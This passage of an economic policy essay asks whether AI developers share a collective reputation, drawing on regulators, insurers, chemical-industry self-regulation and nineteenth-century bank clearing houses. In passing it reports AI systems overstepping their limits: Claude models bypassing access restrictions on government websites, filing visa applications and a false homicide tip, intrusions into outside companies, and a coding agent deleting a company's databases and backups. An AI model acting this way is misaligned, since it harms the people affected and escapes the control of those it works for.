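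When he described the attack, Bonta blamed an internal culture at OpenAI that put growth and speed ahead of safety. That accusation is specific to OpenAI, and anyone making it against another company would need separate evidence.

### The FTC's investigation and the reporting rule

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's 21 July disclosure about the Hugging Face attack, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it began that summer. If both are right, the FTC began investigating in the few weeks before the disclosure, so the investigation cannot have been spillover from it.

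The incidents seem to have shaped the FTC's next step. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each over 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency planned to send demands to other AI organizations and to make executives testify. Unlike the 2025 orders, these demands can lead to a civil case. The investigation officially covers the industry, but it began with two companies that had disclosed serious incidents.

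A stronger case of one company's conduct leading to a rule for all came on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had submitted unauthorized forms and bypassed access restrictions on outside websites, including federal, state and local government sites. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Another had filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact, and it restricted its models' internet access during some testing.

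The same day, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit that oversees AI, announced that every AI company must promptly report such incidents and repair the harm. In a statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the unit called Anthropic's use of government systems "unauthorised and fraudulent". The announcement came within hours of Anthropic's disclosure and referred to it, so the disclosure very probably explains the timing. OpenAI's earlier incidents must have contributed to the decision. The unit named no penalty for ignoring the rule, so other developers may have lost little.

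### Why these incidents are a poor test of spillover

Neither Anthropic, Meta nor Google had any part in the attack on Hugging Face, but each had an incident of its own, and people might think worse of it for that reason alone. If trust in Anthropic fell between June and November, the fall would combine several effects:

fall in trust = spillover from OpenAI + Anthropic's own incidents + other news about AI

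A poll would measure only the total change in a developer's rating. If that change were six points, spillover could account for all of it or none. Researchers would normally look at a developer that had no incident, because its rating would reflect only spillover and other news. But four of the best-known developers were affected, so researchers would have to use a lesser-known one, which people might judge differently anyway.

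The order of the disclosures provides a partial workaround. Between OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's first one, the public knew only of OpenAI's failure. Daily ratings of Anthropic from that short period, unlike later ones, could show whether it lost trust before it had admitted anything.

One developer's failure may also lead to another's punishment by prompting a search for similar incidents. According to the White House, Anthropic discovered its government-website incidents in late September, although TVN24 dates the first visa application to May. By late September, OpenAI's disclosures had given every developer a reason to check its old records. If that is why Anthropic looked, OpenAI's failure contributed to Anthropic's trouble, but Anthropic was still in trouble for its own conduct. This makes it hard to say that Anthropic was punished for OpenAI's failure, and Daimler's settlement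 after the Volkswagen scandal raises the same difficulty.

Counting sanctions is misleading too, because companies supply much of the evidence against themselves. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a number based on OpenAI's own reports. A developer that searched less thoroughly would have reported fewer. OpenAI may have attracted most of the lawsuits because it was the most careless, because its worst incident had an identifiable victim, or because it published more. Altman described the Hugging Face attack as the most serious incident of its kind that OpenAI had seen, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

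### Customers and investors

The best-documented case of people switching between chatbots followed a political dispute rather than an accident. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the American military just after the government broke with Anthropic over the company's safeguards. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that American users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often the next day as the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

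That was a contrast effect, because one company's unpopular decision drew attention to a rival that had decided differently. The effect may have been small relative to ChatGPT's audience. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes the app each day, a fourfold rise means one in 500. Many people also have several chatbots on their phones, so those who downloaded Claude may not have stopped using ChatGPT.

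A customer who objected to the 2026 intrusions had less reason to switch to Claude, since Anthropic had reported intrusions too. It is unclear whether many people changed chatbots because of the intrusions. Business customers' reactions are even harder to observe, because their contracts run for months and they rarely announce why they leave.

Investors' reactions are also uncertain. No event study seems to have measured how AI incidents affect rivals' share prices, as Barnett and King's work did for chemical accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when they disclosed the intrusions, so neither had a daily share price. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, but they are so large that news about advertising or cloud computing can easily hide an AI incident's effect on their share prices.

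Barnett and King excluded accidents that coincided with other company news, and their rule would also exclude the Cruise case. Both parent companies, GM and Alphabet, had listed shares, which would otherwise make the case suitable for such a study, but both published quarterly results on the day of the suspension. GM withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 9% the next day after disappointing cloud sales.

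### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers have done the most to treat AI as one category. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published three optional exclusions for generative AI that apply regardless of who built it. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and finished work.

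Some insurers have gone further. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to the "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity". Under that wording, a hospital using B's agent would have no more cover than one using A's, however good B's record was.

These exclusions appear mainly in the insurance policies of businesses that use AI, so much of their effect on developers is indirect. If an agent's mistake injures a patient and no policy covers the claim, the hospital must pay it or try to recover the money from the developer. A cautious hospital might then decide not to buy an agent from any developer.

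Insurers have responded to AI in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, though often with low limits. A policy with a general limit of $5 million might pay only up to $500,000 for an AI claim. The magazine also describes how a coding agent deleted the live databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent had valid credentials, so there was no intruder, and a cyber policy might not pay. The hospital in the running example would have the same difficulty.

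Many other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has an interest in keeping AI insurable.

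The standard forms for these exclusions appeared six months before the Hugging Face attack, and by November 2025 large insurers had asked regulators to approve broader exclusions, so the attack did not prompt insurers to adopt them. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) links the trend to the spread of AI through business and daily life. Infosecurity Magazine points to AI-related lawsuits, which rose nearly tenfold between 2021 and 2025. They concerned many companies and kinds of harm, including copyright, privacy and discrimination.

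Insurers mainly fear that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, so the exclusions are not evidence that they disapprove of AI. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from AI. On average it will pay 100 claims, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims typically varies from year to year by about

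√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

so the insurer will rarely pay more than $130 million. But if all 10,000 businesses use the same model and a fault harms them together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

The insurer could reduce this danger without excluding AI by limiting how many of its customers rely on any one developer. With five developers and 2,000 customers each, a fault at one would cost $2 billion instead of $10 billion. That works only if the developers' faults are independent. If they train their models in similar ways, a fault in A's models may also be in B's. An insurer that cannot check whether it is has a reason to treat the two alike, even if it believes B is more careful.

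### Which audiences treated the developers alike

Measures against a single company and measures against all companies often came from different parts of the same government. The wider measures also had different causes.

| Audience | Measures against particular companies | Measures covering the category | Did one company's failure cause the wider measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensing agency** | Suspension of Cruise | None at the time | No wider measure to explain |
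| **Legislators** | Senate and Australian inquiries into OpenAI | State laws on companion chatbots | Partly, through the cases of Character.AI and OpenAI |
| **State attorneys general** | Lawsuits against OpenAI | None comparable | No wider measure to explain |
| **Federal officials** | First document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC investigation, incident-reporting rule | Not the investigation, if its reported start is right; largely yes for the reporting rule |
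| **Customers** | Brief rise in deletions of ChatGPT | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Insurers** | None documented | Exclusions for AI | No, they answered many claims and the fear of linked losses |

Much of this pattern comes from what each audience can do. An attorney general who sues needs a defendant and evidence of what that defendant did. Legislators can question a single company, but their laws must cover a kind of product or conduct, because a statute that punished a company by name would invite a constitutional challenge. A developer that has been careful can therefore avoid being sued but still have to comply with the legislation.

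Telling developers apart also costs money. A hospital's insurer may not know which company's model the hospital's software uses, and the hospital can change suppliers partway through a policy. After Bhopal, insurers similarly found it easier to suspect every business that handled chemicals. Officials have another reason to regulate all developers, because an accident at a developer they exempted will draw more criticism than needless paperwork for a careful one.

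Public admiration may therefore do little to protect a company from regulators. Most Britons in YouGov's poll wanted stricter testing rules for every developer.

Public opinion of AI companies in general could affect a lawsuit against one of them. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* cites a Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and it warns that corporate defendants will face jurors who already distrust them. If so, a developer could pay higher damages for its own failure because of what other developers had done. This is a forecast by lawyers that the recent state lawsuits have not yet tested.

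California could withdraw Cruise's permits without affecting Waymo's because it had given each company its own. Insurers could similarly distinguish between developers if they had comparable incident records for each, and charge customers of the developer with the better record less. Reports under the new White House rule might eventually supply those records, provided that developers are equally thorough in finding and reporting incidents.

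## Whether developers have a collective reputation to protect

Some officials and insurers treated AI developers alike in 2026, so each developer already has some stake in how the others behave. The fourth premise of the argument is harder to satisfy. It requires that safer conduct save a developer more than it costs, and that developers have no cheaper way to protect the industry's name. Economic theory suggests when a shared reputation should lead the members of a group to behave well. Chemical companies and nineteenth-century banks each tried to protect their shared reputations, with very different results.

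### When a good record pays

Tirole designed his model of collective reputation for many settings, with corruption as a leading example. In the model, a buyer hires a supplier every year for one of two tasks. The first is more valuable, but a dishonest supplier can do more harm in it. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest do whatever pays them best. The buyer knows how common each type is, but has only some chance of learning that a particular supplier has cheated before.

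A hospital faces a similar choice when it decides whether an AI agent may change patient records or only read them. In a simplified version of the model, let B be a developer's yearly profit when hospitals allow changes, b its profit when they allow only reading, and G what it saves each year by skimping on safety. Let x be the chance that a hospital knows of its past lapses, however many there were, and δ the value of next year's profit relative to this year's. The developer does better by never skimping if

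G < δ × x × (B − b)

Suppose B is $10 million, b is $4 million, x is 50% and δ is 0.9. The right-hand side is $2.7 million, so a developer that could save $2 million a year should forgo the saving. Now suppose hospitals distrust all developers so much that they allow only reading, even by agents from a developer with no known lapses. A clean record then earns nothing extra, so the right-hand side is zero and the developer might as well save the $2 million.

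A bad collective reputation can therefore weaken the incentive to be careful. In Tirole's model, the damage can also last. If something tempts everybody to cheat in a single year, those who cheated have less reason to reform, because buyers may find out about their past anyway. Newcomers come under the same suspicion and get less reward for honesty, so they cheat too. A one-year crackdown does not reverse this, though Tirole presents the asymmetry as an example, not a general result.

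Newcomers suffer in the model because buyers cannot tell how long a supplier has been in business. A hospital can look up when a developer was founded, so a company that started after a disaster should find it somewhat easier to escape suspicion, though it would still have to show that it works differently.

In another version of the model, customers know nothing about individuals. A car buyer doesn't know who fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer does and can dismiss a careless worker. Because customers judge the manufacturer as a whole, it has a reason to discipline its staff. Discipline is much harder across an industry, because Developer B can't dismiss Developer A.

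King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that a whole industry can share a reputation, as Barnett and King recount. Careful firms may then suffer along with careless ones. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, point out that Nike, Gap and Starbucks faced a backlash over working conditions even though their conditions were better than their competitors'. Activists sometimes target responsible firms because these firms are more likely to give in.

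*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) explains when a firm needs its competitors' help. If outsiders can both measure firms' conduct and tell the firms apart, a careful firm can benefit by acting alone. If they can do neither, their reactions are close to arbitrary, and a firm that publishes its record may only make itself easier to criticize. California similarly used OpenAI's own incident reports against the company.

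### Who applies the theory to AI, and who doubts it

Askell and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI, though they rely on shared losses in general, not just reputation. They start with why developers may spend too little on safety. Customers cannot inspect a model for dangers, developers may underestimate the dangers, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Competition makes this worse. If one company cuts its safety work to release a model sooner, its rivals have to do the same or risk falling behind. Drug companies also profit from speed, but regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the losses from their failures.

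All the companies might prefer a slower and safer race. They are more likely to manage it if a careless race would badly hurt them all, which Askell and her co-authors call shared downside. A harsh law that followed one company's disaster would be a shared downside, even if the public blamed only that company. The argument is weaker if being first brings little advantage, and Askell and her co-authors acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better. OpenAI's summary of the paper recommends that companies build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, making public commitments and developing safety benchmarks together.

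The case for a shared reputation is strongest for a catastrophe. Developers train their models by similar methods, so a disaster at one would be real evidence about the rest. Few voters or legislators could judge whether another developer had avoided the same mistake, and a legislature would probably respond with a law that covers both companies. The second developer could then lose much of its business even if its customers still admired it.

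However, audiences that can punish developers individually have often done so. California suspended Cruise but not Waymo, and OpenAI attracted most of the lawsuits over the 2026 intrusions. Anthropic ranks far above OpenAI among Americans familiar with the companies. A developer that expects such treatment has good reason to improve its own conduct but little reason to worry about other developers' conduct.

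Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives this view some indirect support. He argues that developers spend too little on safety partly because none of them could pay for the worst disasters. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so even a company worth $1 trillion could cover only a sixteenth of a comparable loss. Friedman proposes a law that would make the other developers pay whatever the company at fault could not, with riskier companies paying more. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others and share safety tools with them.

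If a shared reputation already gave developers that reason, such a law would be less necessary. But Friedman doesn't discuss reputation, and he would presumably want the law anyway, since a damaged reputation doesn't compensate victims. He also answers the worry that developers would become careless if others had to pay for their mistakes. In the simplest version of his scheme, the others pay only after the company at fault runs out of money.

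### What a safety measure is worth to one developer

The disagreement is largely about the size of two losses. Let S be what every developer loses when any one of them has an incident, and F the extra loss to the one at fault. Let n be the number of developers and d the amount by which a safety measure cuts the chance of an incident at the developer that adopts it. Then

gain to that developer = d × (F + S)

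gain to all developers together = d × (F + n × S)

Suppose there are five developers, S is $10 billion, and a measure that costs $300 million cuts the chance of an incident by one percentage point.

| | If F is zero | If F is $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain to the developer** | $100 million | $350 million |
| **Gain to all five** | $500 million | $750 million |
| **Cost** | $300 million | $300 million |
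| **Would the developer pay alone?** | No | Yes |

When F is zero, the five developers could split the cost, each paying $60 million for a benefit of $100 million. But any one of them would do better by letting the other four pay, so the agreement needs a way to punish a developer that drops out. Once F exceeds $20 billion, a developer that pays the full $300 million alone gains more than it spends and doesn't need an agreement. Joint rules therefore matter most when the whole industry takes the blame, because a company that takes most of the blame for its own failures has enough reason to pay for safety itself.

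In other industries, the loss that fell only on the firm at fault was small after the chemical accidents that Barnett and King studied but large after the software frauds, where accused firms lost a far bigger share of their value than their rivals did. Nobody has measured either this loss or the loss shared across the industry for AI. The lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that the firm-specific loss is substantial, while the federal rule on reporting incidents adds something to the shared loss.

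The formulas also assume that the public learns of every incident. If it learns of only half, the gain to a developer with an F of $25 billion falls from $350 million to $175 million, which is less than the measure costs. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered only months later that its models had broken into three outside companies, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. A developer that cared only about its reputation might have preferred not to look, so Anthropic either had other motives or expected somebody to find out.

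### How a contrast effect changes the sums

Rivals may lose less than S, or even gain, if some of A's customers switch to them. Let K be what each rival gains in this way. Each rival then loses S − K, and

gain to all developers together = d × (F + n × S − (n − 1) × K)

Suppose F is $30 billion, much of it from lost customers, S is $5 billion and K is $7 billion. An incident would cost A $35 billion, so the one-point cut in risk is worth $350 million to A, and A pays the $300 million for it. Each of the four rivals would gain $2 billion from an incident at A, so A's precaution costs each of them $20 million in expected profit. Before paying for the measure, the five companies together gain $270 million from it, which is less than the $300 million it costs.

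In this example, A makes itself safer without any help, and its rivals have some reason to keep their safety methods secret from it. A contrast effect strengthens a developer's motive to be safer than its rivals but weakens its motive to make them safer. These sums leave out the harm to patients and other victims, which could justify the measure even when the developers as a group would rather not pay for it.

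### How the chemical industry protected its name

The chemical industry seems to have found a way to avoid a loss other than safer conduct, which the calculations so far have treated as the only one. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole. The trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

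The codes required members to have certain procedures but not to achieve specific results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could decide by how much, and using less paper in its offices might be enough. Members assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a company for falling short.

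King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. Lenox reports that members did not cut their toxic emissions any faster, and that weak evidence suggested they cut them more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, possibly because membership helped a company argue in court that it had followed accepted practice.

Yet Barnett and King found that accidents did less harm to other chemical firms once the programme had begun. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* adds that the programme raised chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern. The industry apparently protected its shared reputation without polluting less. If AI developers can do something similar, the fourth premise fails, because they would have a collective reputation to protect but could do so without paying for safety.

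These findings are about different kinds of conduct, however. Emissions are a routine part of making chemicals, whereas Barnett and King studied accidents. A company could have become better at preventing explosions while polluting as much as before. Telling the neighbours about a plant's dangers can also help them prepare for an accident, even if nothing inside the plant changes.

Tuck School of Business reports that the industry responded to the emissions study by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members to the programme, and that members then seemed more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. The report comes from one of the study's two authors, who credits their research with helping to cause the change.

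### A club that could expel its members

New York's banks had the power to enforce rules on members that Responsible Care lacked. They founded the New York Clearing House Association in 1853 to settle the payments they owed one another, and it later helped them survive panics. Depositors could not easily tell a sound bank from a weak one, so news of one failure could make them rush to withdraw their money from others. A sound bank that had to sell its assets in a hurry might then fail too.

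During a panic, a member could borrow certificates from the Clearing House and use them to pay other banks, which left it more cash for its depositors. The borrower paid 6% to 10% interest to the banks that lent. This gave stronger banks a reason to help and discouraged weaker ones from borrowing more than they needed. An earlier scheme, in which members pooled their reserves, had been unpopular because careful banks got nothing for supporting reckless ones.

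Members gave up some independence in return. They had to keep large reserves, report their condition every week and open their books whenever the Clearing House asked. It could suspend or expel a bank that refused to help others in a crisis. Yue and Ingram report that their earlier research with Luo found membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%, after adjusting for differences between members and nonmembers. Members also tended to avoid very risky business. Failures became less common among Manhattan's commercial banks as a whole, including nonmembers.

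Some of the 56% probably reflects emergency loans, since a bank that gets help in time can survive even if its managers behaved badly. The Clearing House is still much better evidence than Responsible Care that firms can protect a collective reputation by disciplining one another. Yue and Ingram identify five conditions that affected its success, and AI developers meet only some of them.

| Condition | New York banks | AI developers |
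|---|---|---|
| **Earlier cooperation** | They already settled payments together | Some joint research and testing |
| **A reward for contributing** | Interest on emergency loans | None comparable |
| **Inspection and expulsion** | Weekly reports, audits and expulsion | No industry body with similar powers |
| **A close community** | 50 to 60 banks in one city | Few leading companies, but some are in other countries |
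| **Freedom to regulate themselves** | Considerable until the early 1900s | Antitrust law limits joint punishment |

Expulsion worked as a threat because it cut a bank off from emergency cash. To make the same threat work, an association of AI developers would need to control something its members need. It might share warnings about attacks on their systems, for instance, but withholding a warning from an expelled developer could endanger the public. Competitors that jointly punish another also risk breaking antitrust law, and Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows.

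The Clearing House's other weakness was that it helped only its members. In the panic of 1907 it refused to rescue trust companies, which competed with banks but were not members, and the crisis became much worse. Its failure to contain that panic strengthened the case for government control, and the new Federal Reserve took over its role in 1914. An AI association would be in a similar position if the worst accident happened at a developer that had never joined.

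### Cheaper ways to protect a reputation

A developer could also try to limit the damage from an incident without making one less likely. It has several ways to do this:

- lobbying against new rules, alone or with its competitors;
- advertising the benefits of AI or the virtues of its own brand;
- disowning the company at fault;
- avoiding the label "AI" for its products.

These options are tempting, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose the chance of a serious incident somewhere in the industry is 5% a year, and lobbying would reduce each developer's loss from $10 billion to $6 billion. Lobbying would save each developer an average of $200 million a year (5% × $4 billion), and would probably cost much less than the $300 million safety measure. It would also reduce what developers gain from safety. If S is $6 billion and F is zero, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is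 worth $60 million to a developer, compared with $100 million without lobbying.

AI companies and their investors lobbied heavily in 2025 and 2026, but sometimes on opposing sides, which makes it unlikely that they were defending a common reputation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

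Developers also used advertising to set themselves apart. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic ran commercials that mocked advertisements in chatbots, soon after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would carry them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercials dishonest. The chemical industry's trade association, by contrast, spent millions of dollars to make the whole industry seem more human.

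In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also distanced themselves from xAI, publicly criticizing it for releasing a new model without a published safety report. They were speaking for themselves and not for their employers. It was harder for OpenAI's main competitors to distance themselves from OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, because they had incidents of their own to explain.

Few leading developers seem to have avoided the "AI" label, which still attracts investors and business customers even if it puts off some of the public. Apple came closest by calling its AI features "Apple Intelligence", though that name also shortens to "AI".

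These cheaper responses can fail badly if they depend on hiding a danger. Developers that jointly played down a risk they knew about would share the blame for it, as the tobacco companies did, whereas before they had only been affected by blame spilling over from other developers.

### What the industry's pledges show

AI companies have also made promises together. According to Lawfare, every major developer of the most advanced models except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates its members' work on managing risks. The Forum is voluntary and no government supervises it, so it resembles the early Responsible Care more than the Clearing House. Lawfare suggests following the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers write binding rules for themselves that the government must approve. Voluntary agreements are fragile because members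 can drop out, and compulsory membership would remove that option.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. The Clearing House could inspect its members and punish them, whereas these tests gave each company a limited ability to inspect the other and no way to punish it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Later that month six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a legally nonbinding White House accord on internal controls and outside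 auditors.

Concern for a shared reputation could explain these promises, but so could several other motives. Executives may sincerely fear a disaster. They may also hope to head off stricter laws, hold back a competitor, or slow down without losing customers to companies that don't. The last motive fits Anthropic's earlier decision, in February 2026, to drop a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company explained that acting alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. A developer would worry about falling behind competitors even if the public judged every company separately.

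The timing of Amodei's essay and the White House accord doesn't show whether developers were trying to protect their reputation either. Both came within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, when developers had the most reason to worry about public opinion. But the attack was also new evidence that the models were hard to control, which could have alarmed executives even if they didn't care about public opinion.

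Better evidence that developers have a collective reputation to protect would be a developer that paid to make its rivals safer, or that asked for penalties on the whole industry when it was not in trouble. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, but it was then under investigation, and a company under investigation benefits if the government turns its attention to the whole industry.

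### If the hostility is about jobs and electricity

Even a developer with a perfect safety record would face people who worry about losing their jobs or paying more for electricity. Safety spending would not address those worries, so a developer that wants to be liked might do better to spend the money on addressing them. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise residents' bills.

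This objection limits what safety can achieve, but it doesn't defeat the argument. S is only the additional loss an incident causes, so it excludes any resentment people would feel toward AI companies even without an incident.

Existing hostility can still affect how much an accident harms developers. Suppose a legislature will pass an expensive law once 60% of voters consider AI an urgent problem, and a catastrophe would raise the share by 15 points. If worries about jobs have already brought the share to 50%, a catastrophe would cause the law to pass. At 30% even a catastrophe wouldn't be enough, and at 65% the law would pass anyway. Developers therefore have the most to gain from preventing an accident when the public is uneasy but legislators have not yet acted.

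Nuclear power was in roughly that position in 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island brought much stricter regulation to an industry that already had many opponents. Barnett and King note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even minor lapses in airline security led to public demands for stricter and more expensive rules. Many Americans already tell pollsters that they want strict regulation of AI, so a catastrophe might hurt developers merely by making those people care enough to vote on the issue.
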